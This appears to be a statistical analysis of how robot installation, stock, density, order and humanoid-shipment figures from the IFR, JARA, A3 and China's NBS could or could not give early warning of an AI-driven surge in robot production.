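If installations doubled in a year, the stock's growth rate would rise from 9% to 19.5%. The table extends this case to 2029, with installations doubling every year, and compares it with the IFR's forecast. The IFR gives forecasts for 2026 and 2029, and the forecast figures for 2027 and 2028 assume steady growth between them.

| Year | Installations on the IFR's forecast | Growth of the stock | Installations if they doubled yearly | Growth of the stock |
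|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 655,000 | 8.7% | 1.2 million | 19.5% |
| 2027 | about 702,000 | 8.2% | 2.4 million | 36% |
| 2028 | about 752,000 | 7.6% | 4.8 million | 55% |
| 2029 | 806,000 | 6.4% | 9.6 million | 73% |

In the doubling case, where installations double every year, the world would have about 22 million industrial robots by the end of 2029, more than four times as many as in 2025, but the stock would not have doubled in any single year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-year doubling time for robots that build robots. The stock would reach that speed only after installations had doubled annually for at least four years.

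On the IFR's forecast, the stock would grow more slowly each year, even though installations would keep rising by about 7% a year after 2026, because retirements are about to rise quickly. Jurkat and colleagues calculated that the rule retired an average of about 7% of the world's stock each year between 1993 and 2019, and never less than 4.6%. In 2025 the share was only about 4%, because companies had installed so few robots in 2013 compared with today. Installations then rose from about 213,000 in 2014 to 393,000 in 2017, and the IFR will retire the robots from 2017 in 2029. Slower stock growth at the end of the decade could therefore lead to headlines about slowing automation, even though it would reflect purchases made twelve years earlier.

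A different retirement rule would remove these echoes but would not make a surge much easier to see. Economists usually assume that a fixed share of machines wears out each year, and Jurkat and colleagues found that a rate of 5% comes closest to reproducing the IFR's stock. At that rate, doubling installations in 2026 would raise the stock by about 19%, almost the same as under the IFR's rule, because the smoothing comes mainly from the size of the existing stock. If robots were assumed to last only five years, the stock would be smaller and the same doubling would increase it by about 25%.

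Installations are the better series to watch, but they are also more erratic. They grew by 31% in 2021, after two weak years around the start of the pandemic, and then stayed near the new level for three years. In 2024 they were 2% below their 2022 peak, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). A single year of 30% growth is therefore weak evidence of a fundamental change, and two such years in a row would be much stronger evidence. But the IFR releases its figures once a year, so a second year of evidence takes another twelve months to arrive.

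### Late figures and cautious forecasts

The IFR published its figures for 2021 on 13 October 2022, those for 2024 on 25 September 2025, and those for 2025 on 24 September 2026, each around nine months after the year ended. The survey closes around May, almost four months before publication. If the IFR released provisional totals in early June, it could shorten the delay by more than a third without collecting any data sooner. It also ran a separate survey of humanoid makers for 2025, which closed on 9 March 2026, and published its humanoid figure on 30 September.

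Forecasts could also help fill the gap. The IFR asks no questions about the future in its main survey, but it runs a separate forecast survey later in the year. Müller explains that the forecasts are based on economic conditions, technological progress, and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations.

These forecasts have a mixed record. In the table, the 2021 forecast comes from Verdict, a business news site, which worded it loosely, and the 2024 outlook for China comes from The Robot Report, a trade publication. The 2025 world forecast comes from the IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). The outlooks for China and Japan come from the same release, as carried by I-Connect007 under the same title.

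| Edition | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | World sales almost double by 2021 | Up by about a third from 2017 |
| 2024 | China grows by 5% to 10% a year on average until 2027 | Up 20% in 2025 |
| 2025 | World installs 575,000 in 2025, up 6% | 603,000, up 11% |
| 2025 | China grows by 10% a year on average until 2028 | Up 20% in 2025 |
| 2025 | Japan grows slightly in 2025 | Down 19% |
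| 2026 | World installs 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 | Not yet known |

The IFR made its 2018 forecast three years ahead and could not have allowed for a pandemic. Its forecast for 2025 is harder to excuse, because it was published when almost three-quarters of the year had passed. That forecast was less than 5% below the actual number of robots, but it underestimated the year's growth by nearly half. The total error was this small partly because the errors for China and Japan were in opposite directions.

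The two forecasts for China are averages over several years, so they could still turn out right if growth slows, as the IFR evidently expects. After a year of 20% growth, its 2026 outlook for China is again an average of 5% to 10% a year until 2029. In a mature industry, growth usually returns to normal after an unusual year, but the IFR's longer forecasts, which assume this, are likely to miss the start of a lasting acceleration.

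The forecast for the current year is more useful, because by September robot makers have seen more than half a year of orders. If orders had doubled, the makers would presumably tell the IFR, and readers would learn of it about three months before the end of the year instead of nine months after. The error for 2025 suggests that readers should ignore differences of a few percentage points. But a forecast of a million installations for 2027 would be hard to dismiss as ordinary error, since the IFR does not expect installations to reach 806,000 until 2029.

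### Machines in other counts

A surge might also begin among machines that the industrial total does not include. The IFR counts vehicles that carry goods around a warehouse, for example, as professional service robots. It put sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, up 24%, a rate that would double sales in a little over three years. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of these, up 21%. Hospitality robots, such as machines that guide visitors, came second, and cleaning robots third.

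Many customers now rent service robots instead of buying them. In the United States, renting is already the most common arrangement for transport robots. Worldwide, the rented fleet of transport and logistics robots grew by 42% in 2024, according to the IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. Sales figures alone may therefore understate how quickly these machines are spreading, but the IFR also asks suppliers about their rented fleets.

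The service-robot figures are also much less complete than the industrial ones. The 2026 edition draws on a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale the results up to the whole industry. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reported 944 known service-robot producers, many of which had not yet brought a product to market. The sample changes every year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparisons between editions.

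Sales totals from different IFR editions may not be comparable, as the figures for transport robots show. The IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* reported sales of nearly 113,000 for 2023. A year later, the IFR reported sales of 102,900 for 2024 and called this a 14% rise, which implies 2023 sales of only about 90,000. The newer sample presumably contained different suppliers. Comparing the two published totals would therefore give a 9% fall instead of a 14% rise. The growth rate within one edition is safer to use, although it only describes the suppliers who answered.

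Laboratory robots matter for a related reason, since AI systems that ran their own experiments would need machines to handle samples. The IFR has no headline series for them. Its 2025 edition made medical robots a third category alongside industrial and service robots, and this category includes laboratory, surgical and rehabilitation robots. Medical robot sales rose by 91% in 2024, to about 16,700. According to the IFR's *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*, sales of rehabilitation and non-invasive therapy robots grew by 106% and those of surgical robots by 41%, so the overall figure does not measure laboratory automation. In 2025, medical robot sales grew by 19%, mainly because sales of surgical robots rose by 57% to 8,400.

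Some laboratories use ordinary industrial arms, and the IFR counts every robot with a typical industrial structure in its industrial total, even if the robot mixes drinks in a bar or helps with medical diagnosis. The same robot can also appear in the service or medical figures. Starting with the 2024 data, the IFR has separate categories for these cases, which should make the overlap easier to remove.

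The industrial total excludes drones unless they carry a programmable arm. The IFR sorts service robots mainly by application, so any drones in its survey would be spread across groups such as inspection and agriculture. The IFR surveys humanoids separately but published their sales with the service robots. If humanoids took over factory work, a reader who followed only the industrial series might miss it. The IFR also promises never to rank companies, so its survey would not show that one humanoid maker was far outselling the others.

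### Better robots and robots that nobody sells

AI might make each robot more useful without increasing the number of robots. The IFR counts every industrial robot as one unit, whatever its size or quality, so an arm from 2014 that repeats a single weld counts the same as a new one that can sort mixed parts by sight. Jurkat and colleagues point out that if robots improve over time, a count adjusted for quality would grow faster than the published one. Prices are little help in making this adjustment. The average price has fallen partly because buyers have chosen smaller robots, and the robot accounts for only about a third of the cost of an installed system. If better software let existing arms do twice as much work, neither installations nor the stock would change.

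Jurkat and colleagues note that the IFR also counts only robots that makers sell on the open market, which leaves out those that a company builds for its own use. This omission has probably been small for most of the industry's history, since few car companies want to design their own welding arms. It could become large if AI made robots much more valuable, because a company with the best robots might earn more by using them than by selling them. In the extreme case, a company's robots would build more robots for its own factories, and none of them would enter the industrial count until the company began to sell them.

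## Robot density and why it can mislead

The IFR also uses its estimate of working robots to calculate robot density, the figure behind most rankings of the world's most automated countries. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) calls density a barometer of automation in manufacturing. For a country with S working robots and E people employed in manufacturing,

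density = 10,000 × S / E

If the stock grows by a fraction s and employment by a fraction e, density grows by a fraction d, where

1 + d = (1 + s) / (1 + e)

For small changes, the growth rate of robot density is roughly the growth rate of the robot stock minus that of manufacturing employment. Density therefore rises when factories lay people off, even if nobody buys a robot. Suppose a country has 10,000 robots and a million manufacturing workers, which gives a density of 100 robots per 10,000 workers. If a recession eliminates 100,000 of the jobs and the number of robots stays the same, density rises to 111. The country would have reached the same figure by keeping all its workers and adding 1,100 robots.

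The IFR takes its employment figures from the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices, according to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026). Müller explains that these figures arrive with a long delay, so the IFR often has to use preliminary numbers or estimates and revise them later. A change of employment data cut China's published robot density by about two-thirds.

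### How China fell from 3rd place to 22nd

In November 2024, the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* gave China a density of 470 for 2023, behind only South Korea and Singapore. Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, said that China had achieved this "despite a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". In April 2026, the IFR gave China a density of 166 for 2024, ranking it 22nd. China's stock grew from about 1.76 million robots to 2.03 million during 2024.

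The IFR attributed the new figure to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. Rearranging the density formula shows how many workers it had assumed before and after:

2023: 10,000 × 1,760,000 / 470 ≈ 37 million

2024: 10,000 × 2,027,190 / 166 ≈ 122 million

The one-year increase of 85 million in China's implied manufacturing workforce came from the IFR's correction, not from hiring. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael had already used the same calculation to find the problem. For the United States and Japan, the implied workforces were close to official figures. For China, the implied 37 million was close to the 35.8 million manufacturing employees that the statistical yearbook listed under "urban non-private units" for 2023. This category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private and rural companies. China's 2023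 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

Using the 105 million, ameliakmichael estimated a density of 167 for 2023, and later noted how close this was to the IFR's new figure of 166. The match is partly luck, because the IFR's figure is for 2024 and its implied workforce of 122 million suggests that it includes the self-employed. The IFR also reported that China's density grew by 17% in 2024, so its revised figure for 2023 must be about 142. It is debatable whether self-employed people, such as a furniture maker who works alone, belong in a measure of factory automation, but leaving them out would raise China's density by about a sixth.

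The old figures had already entered policy debates. *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, took its headline claim from them. The new series makes that claim very hard to defend. It puts China's density at 193 in 2025, up 147% from 2020, which implies about 78 in 2020. The IFR's *China robot installations grew by 44 percent* originally put the 2020 figure at 246. Even in 2025, China was far behind the United States, which had a density of 323.

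Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International welcomed the correction and said that people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power "when it comes to certain data points" (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). The correction did not change the number of robots in China, which matters more than density for how much its factories could produce.

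### South Korea and the world average

China's correction also changed the averages for Asia and the world, and South Korea's figure has moved sharply as well. These are the densities the IFR published:

| Year described | Published | World | Asia | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | November 2024 | 162 | 182 | 1,012 | 470 |
| 2024 | September 2025 | 177 | 204 | – | – |
| 2024 | April 2026 | 132 | 131 | 1,220 | 166 |
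| 2025 | November 2026 | 152 | 144 | 1,066 | 193 |

The two world averages for 2024 come from the same edition of *World Robotics*, seven months apart. Dividing the world stock by each average shows that the lower one is based on about 90 million more workers, nearly all of them from China's correction. A reader who compared 162 for 2023 with 132 for 2024 might conclude that factories had scrapped a large share of their robots, although the stock grew by 9% that year.

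The rise from 132 to 152 in 2025 is also suspicious. Density grew by 15% while the stock of robots grew by 9%, which implies that manufacturing employment fell by about 5%, or 19 million jobs. But density rose by only 10% in Asia, 5% in North America and 4% in the European Union. The world average could have risen faster than all three if employment had shifted sharply towards countries with many robots. It seems more likely that the IFR changed its employment data or the set of countries it covers, but its press releases do not explain the jump.

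South Korea's density rose by 21% in 2024 and fell by 13% in 2025. Müller reports that the country has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019. At that pace, twelve years of installations would give a stock of roughly 370,000, so each year's installations would add only about 8% even if no robots retired. The swings must therefore come mostly from the employment figures. If the stock had stayed constant, manufacturing employment would have had to fall by 17% and then rise by 14% to produce them.

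The IFR's April release attributes South Korea's high density to its electronics and car industries, but neither it nor the November release explains the swing. The most plausible explanation is the use of preliminary employment data, which Müller warns about in general without mentioning South Korea.

### The ranking for 2025

The IFR published its latest ranking on 12 November 2026. The table adds figures from Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE*, an Italian report on the release.

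| Rank in 2025 | Country | Density in 2024 | Density in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | −13% |
| 2 | Singapore | 818 | 873 | +7% |
| 3 | Germany | 449 | 469 | +4% |
| 4 | Japan | 446 | 452 | +1% |
| 5 | Sweden | 377 | 392 | +4% |
| 6 | Denmark | 329 | 352 | +7% |
| 7 | Slovenia | 315 | 340 | +8% |
| 8 | United States | 307 | 323 | +5% |
| 13 | Italy | 237 | 246 | +4% |
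| 19 | China | 166 | 193 | +16% |

Density rose in Germany, Japan and Italy even though all three installed fewer robots than in 2024. Mexico's density rose from 62 to 64 even as its installations fell for a third consecutive year, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). Density can rise while installations fall because it depends on the stock of robots, which grows as long as a country installs more robots than the IFR removes from its count.

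The German version of the release is the better source for growth over five years. The IFR's *Roboterdichte* gives increases between 2020 and 2025 of about 35% for the European Union, 24% for North America and 47% for Asia, and 147% for China. The English version carried on the newswires (IFR, 2026) is missing the percent signs. It gives China's increase as "by 147", which a reader could easily take to mean 147 robots per 10,000 workers. That would put China's 2020 density at 46 instead of 78.

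### What density is good for

Density is useful for comparing countries of different sizes. In 2024, China had about 4.5 times as many robots as Japan, but about twelve times as many manufacturing workers. China would therefore rank far ahead by number of robots, even though Japan had many more robots per manufacturing worker. Singapore ranks second in density with only a small fleet because it has few manufacturing workers.

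Comparing robot densities is less fair between countries with different industries. Car plants use many robots, so a country that makes cars will usually have a higher density than one that makes clothes, even if both automate everything worth automating. The contents list of Müller's 2025 report shows separate densities for the car industry and the rest of manufacturing, which partly corrects for this. Density is also not adjusted for wages, although a robot saves its owner more money where labour is expensive.

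Density may help to show where robot sales have room to grow. Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that markets with many robots per worker tend to grow more slowly than those with few. Her firm expects shipments to India to grow by 12.5% a year through 2030, compared with 6.7% for the world. China's rapid growth fits this pattern better since the correction, which puts its density at a moderate level. A surge is therefore probably less likely in the countries at the top of the ranking.

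A country can also have a high robot density without being good at making robots. The government-funded Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade surveyed experts on the manufacturing-robot industries of six countries. South Korea came last with 72.9 points, according to Kim (김), in *로봇 강국 한국의 민낯…보급은 세계 1위, 산업 경쟁력은 최하위*. Its weakest area was the supply of parts and software, at 64 points. If AI-directed machines began to build more machines, a country's ability to make robots and their parts would matter more than how many robots it already had per worker.

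### Why it would make a poor alarm

The errors in robot density are as large as the change it would need to detect. If employment held steady, a doubling of world installations in 2026 would raise both the stock of robots and density by 19.5%. South Korea's published density rose slightly more than that in 2024, even though its installations fell by 3%. A threshold low enough to detect a doubling of world installations would therefore have produced a false alarm in South Korea.

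Density also comes out later than the figures it is based on. The IFR published its 2025 ranking seven weeks after its figures for installations and stock, and the corrected ranking for 2024 came more than 15 months after that year ended. Anyone who waits for density gains only an employment figure, which national statistics offices often publish sooner.

Density could even fall while the number of robots rises in the early stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, when more people take manual jobs. If manufacturing employment doubled over five years while the robot stock kept growing by 9% a year, density would fall by 23%. A government that measured automation by density would see a decline during an enormous expansion of production.

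If robots later began to replace people, density would rise very quickly, but it would not show how much production capacity had grown. If a country doubled its robots and halved its factory workforce, its density would quadruple. The same would happen if it kept the same number of robots and lost three-quarters of its factory jobs, as might happen in an industrial collapse. A factory with no workers would have infinite density, whether it contained ten robots or ten thousand.

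Even when employment is steady, the ratio doesn't show how many machines a country has added. China's density rose by 27 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025, which means roughly 330,000 more robots for its workforce of about 122 million. The same rise in Japan, which has about 10 million manufacturing workers, would take only about 27,000. For early warning, it is better to track robots and jobs separately. A surge in installations would suggest that companies were expanding production if factory employment was also rising, but that robots were replacing people if it was falling.

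## Monthly and quarterly figures on orders, output and trade

The IFR publishes its count of installations almost nine months after the year ends. Narrower figures come out much sooner from China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), the Japan Robot Association (JARA), the North American trade group Association for Advancing Automation (A3), and individual robot makers such as Japan's Fanuc.

| Series | What it covers | When it appears | Latest growth on a year earlier |
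|---|---|---|---|
| NBS output | Industrial robots made in China | Monthly, after about two weeks | +26% in October 2026 |
| JARA orders | Orders for robots and some related machines from JARA's members | Quarterly, after about three weeks | +36% in number and +47% in value, third quarter of 2026 |
| A3 orders | Robots ordered by companies in the United States and Canada | Quarterly, within three months | +25% in number, third quarter of 2026 |
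| Fanuc's accounts | Everything Fanuc sells | Quarterly, after about three weeks | +15% in sales, third quarter of 2026 |

All of these figures are growing faster than the 9% that the IFR forecasts for world installations in 2026. Either the forecast is too low, as it was for 2025, or orders and output overstate the growth in robots at work.

### China's monthly output

The NBS published its October figure on 16 November 2026, according to *China’s economy generally stable in October, powered by innovation, industrial upgrading* (Global Times, 2026). *China’s value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters* (Global Times, 2026) reports that output grew by 29.1% over the first three quarters. At that rate it would double in 2.7 years.

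The bureau's totals are far higher than the IFR's count for the same country. For 2024, the NBS reported output of about 556,000 industrial robots, while the IFR's figures imply that companies in China installed about 295,000. The two numbers describe different stages, and this identity connects them:

output + imports = installations + exports + additions to stock + machines the IFR does not count

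The IFR counts an imported robot once a Chinese factory installs it, but the NBS never counts it as output. The other three terms must therefore add up to the gap of 261,000 plus the number of imported robots.

Exports are the simplest of the three explanations. A robot that a factory in Shanghai builds for a customer in Thailand counts towards Chinese output but Thai installations. Additions to stock cannot explain much of a gap that lasts for years, since makers would soon have more unsold robots than they could sell in a year. Stocks matter more over a few months, when makers may build ahead of orders that never come. Differences in definition probably explain a good deal of the gap. The IFR excludes machinery built for a single purpose and counts warehouse vehicles as service robots, and a national category could easily include some of both. The IFR may also miss some Chinese makers that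 do not report to it.

A wider definition does little harm to an early warning as long as it stays the same, because the growth rate would still be roughly right. Stock-building is a bigger problem, because it looks like a surge in deployment until makers cut production. Sales data from China's tax authority, based on value-added tax invoices, provide a partial check. Industrial-robot sales rose 41.7% year on year in October 2025, according to 人民網日本語版's *産業用ロボット、10月の売上は前年比41.7％増* (2025). An invoice shows that a robot was sold, but the buyer may be a distributor that is holding it in stock.

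Total manufacturing investment in China fell by 2.9% in the first ten months of 2026, according to WAM's *Chinese economy maintains stable growth in October* (2026). The output series doesn't show whether manufacturers are spending a larger share of this smaller budget on robots or whether the extra robots are being exported or stored.

### Japanese orders

JARA collects monthly data from its member companies and publishes a quarterly summary. Its *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), released on 22 October, reports third-quarter orders for 67,003 machines worth ¥325.4 billion, the highest value on record. The number of machines produced rose by 8%, much less than orders did.

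The headline figure covers robots and chip mounters, machines that place electronic components on circuit boards and that the IFR leaves out. JARA's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績【会員ベース】* (2026) lists mounters separately, and they made up 42% of the value of orders in the third quarter. Their share is large because they are expensive. The average machine exported for mounting components cost about ¥20 million, compared with ¥2.5 million for the average welding robot.

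Excluding mounters and other equipment, robot orders came to ¥177.9 billion, up 42% on the year, which is still fast enough to double them in two years. But they were only 9% above their previous peak, in the third quarter of 2022, whereas total orders were 27% above theirs. The robot-only series is the better one to follow for early warning.

### North American orders, company accounts and trade codes

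Growth in North American robot orders can change sharply in one quarter, because a few large projects can shift the total in a market of this size. In the first half of 2026, companies ordered 17,995 robots, only 2% more than a year earlier, because carmakers cut their orders by 25%, according to American Machinist's *North American Robot Demand Growing* (2026). In the third quarter, orders rose by 25% to 10,989. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that orders from car-parts makers rose by 90% and those from semiconductor and electronics companies by 98%.

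Orders in 2026 look less striking when compared with 2021. North American companies bought 39,708 robots in 2021, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Industrial robot sales have ‘strongest year ever’ in 2021*. Orders for the first nine months of 2026 came to 28,984, so the fourth quarter would have to bring another 10,724 to match the 2021 total.

Robot makers' accounts are useful because a surge might begin at one company and barely affect a national total. Fanuc's sales for July to September 2026 were ¥242.7 billion, up from ¥211.2 billion, according to finanzen.at's *FANUC informierte über die jüngsten Quartalsergebnisse* (2026). Sales mostly reflect orders from earlier quarters, so the order book would give earlier warning. *Fanuc liefert, die Börse zögert* (Grimm, 2026) describes Fanuc's order book as full and notes that the company has raised its forecast. But Fanuc also makes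 machine tools and their controls, so its totals don't measure robot demand alone. The same is true of Yaskawa, another large Japanese robot maker, which also sells motors and drives. The Swiss company ABB agreed in 2025 to sell its robot business to SoftBank, and such a sale can interrupt or end a data series.

Customs offices publish monthly trade data, which are better at showing where robots go than how many there are. They sort the data by the codes of the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of goods. Code 8479.50 covers industrial robots "not elsewhere specified or included", so customs officers generally classify a robot built for one function with other machines for that function. A welding robot, for example, may count as welding equipment. In 2022, the HS added a separate code, 8428.70, for robots that lift and handle goods. Anyone who follows only 8479.50 could mistake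 this reclassification for a fall in trade.

### How far orders run ahead

The IFR has no quarterly series, so the clearest way to measure how far orders lead shipments is to use Japanese data. The dates below are based on the total value of orders and of shipments in successive editions of JARA's quarterly tables.

| Turning point | Orders | Shipments | Lead of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump of 2018–2019 | Peaked in Q1 2018 | Dropped clearly in Q1 2019 | Four quarters |
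| Boom of 2020–2021 | Jumped in Q4 2020 | Jumped in Q1 2021 | One quarter |
| Slump of 2022–2023 | Peaked in Q1 2022 | Peaked in Q4 2022 | Three quarters |
| Recovery of 2024 | Lowest in Q4 2023 | Lowest in Q2 2024 | Two quarters |

Orders gave more notice of slumps than of booms. In 2018, orders to JARA's members fell by 25% between the first and last quarters while shipments fell by only 4%, because robot makers can keep working through old orders for months after new orders fall. In a boom, a robot maker with spare capacity can ship more almost at once. JARA's tables for 2021 show that orders rose by 30% in the last quarter of 2020 and shipments rose by 27% in the first quarter of 2021.

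The leads are also uncertain by a quarter or two. JARA's figures for robots without mounters put the 2022 peak in orders in the third quarter, only one quarter before the peak in shipments. Installation adds more time, perhaps months if the robot goes through an integrator. Orders probably run two or three quarters ahead of installations at the start of an ordinary boom. The lead would probably be longer in a demand shock (a sudden large rise in orders), because robot makers could not keep up.

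The IFR's yearly count gives a rougher check. JARA's *マニピュレータ，ロボット統計推移表* gives the number of machines ordered each year from members and non-members together.

| Year | Change in Japanese orders | Change in world installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +29% | +30% |
| 2018 | +6% | +1% (first estimate) |
| 2019 | −19% | about −9% |
| 2020 | +4% | +0.5% |
| 2021 | +42% | +31% |
| 2022 | 0% | about +7% |
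| 2023 | −34% | little change |

The change for 2019 follows from the IFR's counts of 422,000 installations in 2018 and 384,000 in 2020 (IFR 2021). The two series usually moved in the same direction in the same year, which fits a lead of less than a year, but Japanese orders swung much more. In 2023 they fell by a third while world installations hardly changed. This was partly because makers were still delivering earlier orders, and perhaps also because Chinese makers, whose sales JARA does not cover, were gaining market share.

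Monthly and quarterly figures give earlier warning mostly because they are published sooner. JARA usually releases fourth-quarter figures in late January, and orders in the last quarter of 2024 were 33% higher than a year earlier. A reader could therefore have seen the upturn about 20 months before the IFR reported that installations had grown in 2025. Installations grew by only 11%, however, so the growth in orders overstated the upturn.

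### Two false alarms

Japanese orders have boomed and then collapsed twice in the past decade, and both booms might have looked like the start of something larger. The table compares them with the current upswing.

| | Boom that peaked in early 2018 | Boom that peaked in early 2022 | Since late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in quarterly orders from the previous low | +70% | +65% | +106% so far |
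| Fastest growth on a year earlier | +42% | +56% | +47% |
| Quarters in a row with growth above 20% | 5 | 4 | 8 so far |
| Fall from the peak to the next low | −29% | −38% | Not yet known |

The first boom depended heavily on China, which took 59% of the increase in Japan's robot exports in 2017. In 2018, the IFR forecast that world sales would keep growing strongly until 2021. In April 2019, Robohub's *2018 industrial robot sales barely eke out year-over-year gain* (2019) reported that growth had almost stopped. It noted that China's car sales had fallen for the first time in 28 years, and that robot sales to the car industry had dropped by 15% in China and 26% in the United States. Japan's quarterly exports to China fell by nearly half between the third quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019.

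During the second boom, industry associations gave reasons why demand might have changed permanently. JARA's *2021年度 事業報告書* (2022) cited demand from China and companies' desire to keep operating with less human contact during the pandemic. A3 pointed to labour shortages in North America. Müller (2022), in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots*, called the pandemic a "digitalization booster". The IFR's president, Marina Bill, said the use of robotics was growing "at a breathtaking speed".

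The IFR published her comment in October 2022, after total Japanese orders had fallen for two quarters. Yearly totals looked strong for even longer. In January 2023, Seisanzai Japan's *Despite challenges, Japan's industrial robots hit record high in 2022* (2023) reported a record year, although orders in the year's last quarter were down 4.3%. In June, Seisanzai Japan (2023) reported record orders for 2022 with non-members included, although orders for the first quarter of 2023 had by then come in 19% lower than a year earlier.

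The second boom was partly real, since world installations stayed near their new level after orders collapsed. Companies had moved to a higher rate of buying, but that rate then levelled off, whereas in an industrial explosion it would have to keep rising.

An alarm triggered whenever JARA's total orders grew by more than 20% year on year for two consecutive quarters would have been false in 2017 and 2021, and would have gone off again in 2025. Requiring orders to double within a year would have avoided both false alarms, but would have produced one in 2010, when orders rose by 117% only because they had fallen by half in 2009. They were still below their 2007 level.

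A rule requiring six quarters of rapid growth would have excluded both recent booms. It would have triggered a warning in the spring of 2026, but mainly because of chip mounters. Orders for robots alone grew by more than 20% in all four quarters of 2021, but since 2023 they have not grown that fast for more than two quarters in a row. Six quarters is also a long time for the ministry to wait, because if the number of robots were doubling every year, it would nearly triple in that time.

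### What the figures cannot separate

Buyers who fear long delivery times may order a robot from each of two makers and later cancel one order. Orders would then rise faster than real demand, especially when parts are scarce, as they were in 2021. JARA's yearly figures suggest the effect was modest in the last boom. From 2021 to 2023, Japanese makers took orders for about 797,000 machines and shipped about 772,000, a difference of 3%. If many buyers had cancelled duplicates, the difference should have been larger, unless makers had already subtracted cancellations from their order figures.

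Tariffs can produce a similar pattern. A company that expects a robot to cost 20% more next year may order it now, which raises orders this year and lowers them the next. Order totals don't show why customers bought, so the early buying would become apparent only when orders later fell.

Exchange rates distort any series measured in money. Japan exports about four-fifths of its robots, and if the yen fell from 100 to 150 to the dollar, a robot priced at $50,000 would bring in ¥7.5 million instead of ¥5 million. Counting machines avoids this problem but gives a small arm the same weight as a large one. A change in product mix can also look like a currency effect. In the third quarter of 2026, JARA's total shipments rose by 5% in number and 22% in value. The value of robots alone rose by only 7%, so most of the difference came from expensive chip mounters.

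Ordinary investment cycles are the hardest explanation to rule out. Japanese machine-tool orders were 60.4% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Surge 60.4% In September* (2026), a faster rise than in robot orders. RTTNews' *Japan Or Machinery Orders Sink 0.3% In September* (2026) reports that core machinery orders, a broader measure of business investment in Japan, rose by 14.1% in the third quarter. A3 links the rise in North American robot orders to a general expansion in manufacturing. Robot orders are therefore rising along with orders for other equipment, as they would in a normal upswing. But an industrial explosion would also need enormous numbers of machine tools, so a broad boom does not rule one out.

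In the third quarter of 2026, JARA's members took robot orders worth about a third more than the robots they shipped. If customers want all of those robots, shipments should rise sharply during 2027. If many customers have ordered twice or bought early, new orders will probably fall before shipments catch up.

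## Humanoid robots shipped and humanoid robots promised

Orders for factory robot arms rise and fall with the ordinary investment cycle, which would make the first effects of AI hard to pick out. Humanoids have no such cycle yet, because makers sold very few before 2024. Estimates of humanoid shipments now appear within about two months of the period they cover, but they come from market-research firms that probably rely on what the makers tell them. The estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to about 18,000 robots.

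### Counting the humanoids of 2025

Omdia put world shipments of humanoid robots at about 13,000, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives about 16,000. Denain and Rivière (2026) also estimate roughly 16,000 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI.

Published market shares and growth rates imply higher totals. Unitree's listing prospectus puts its 2025 shipments at more than 5,500 humanoids and its share of the world market at 32.4%, according to Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ* (2026). That implies a world total of

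5,500 / 0.324 ≈ 17,000

Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a figure from the news agency Xinhua of 14,400 humanoids from Chinese makers, roughly 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, forecasts more than 510,000 in 2030 after growth of nearly 95% a year. If IDC counts that growth from 2025, its starting figure is also about 18,000.

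Some of the spread comes from counting robots at different stages. Omdia counts shipments, Counterpoint Research uses the word "installations", and Epoch AI estimates production. These counts can differ even within one company. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered over 5,500 to end customers, and its orders exceeded its deliveries.

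Early publication probably caused further errors. Omdia's total was in the news by 9 January 2026, and Counterpoint Research's came out five days later. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 robots, and Counterpoint Research's 27% share implies about 4,300, both well below the company's own figure of 5,500. Using Unitree's figure would raise Counterpoint Research's total to about 17,200, close to what the prospectus implies. Omdia seems to have revised its estimate later, because in June *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cited it for more than 5,000 Unitree robots.

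For AgiBot, the Shanghai company that leads both rankings, the estimates may instead be too high. Omdia credits it with shipping 5,168 robots in 2025, and Counterpoint Research with about 5,100. AGIBOT (2026) says that the company took nearly two years to build its first 1,000 robots, about another year to reach 5,000, and three more months to reach 10,000 at the end of March 2026. On that timeline, it built its 5,000th robot around the end of 2025 and made only about 4,000 robots that year. Both research firms may have mistaken AgiBot's total production to date for its 2025 shipments, although the company's dates are too rough to be sure.

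Counts also depend on how each source defines a humanoid robot. Unitree counts only two-legged machines, while Counterpoint Research includes makers such as Galbot, which sells a wheeled model with two arms. The IFR's total of about 7,000 is much lower because its definition is narrower. Unitree's prospectus (2026) warns that industry statistics from different sources are not fully comparable.

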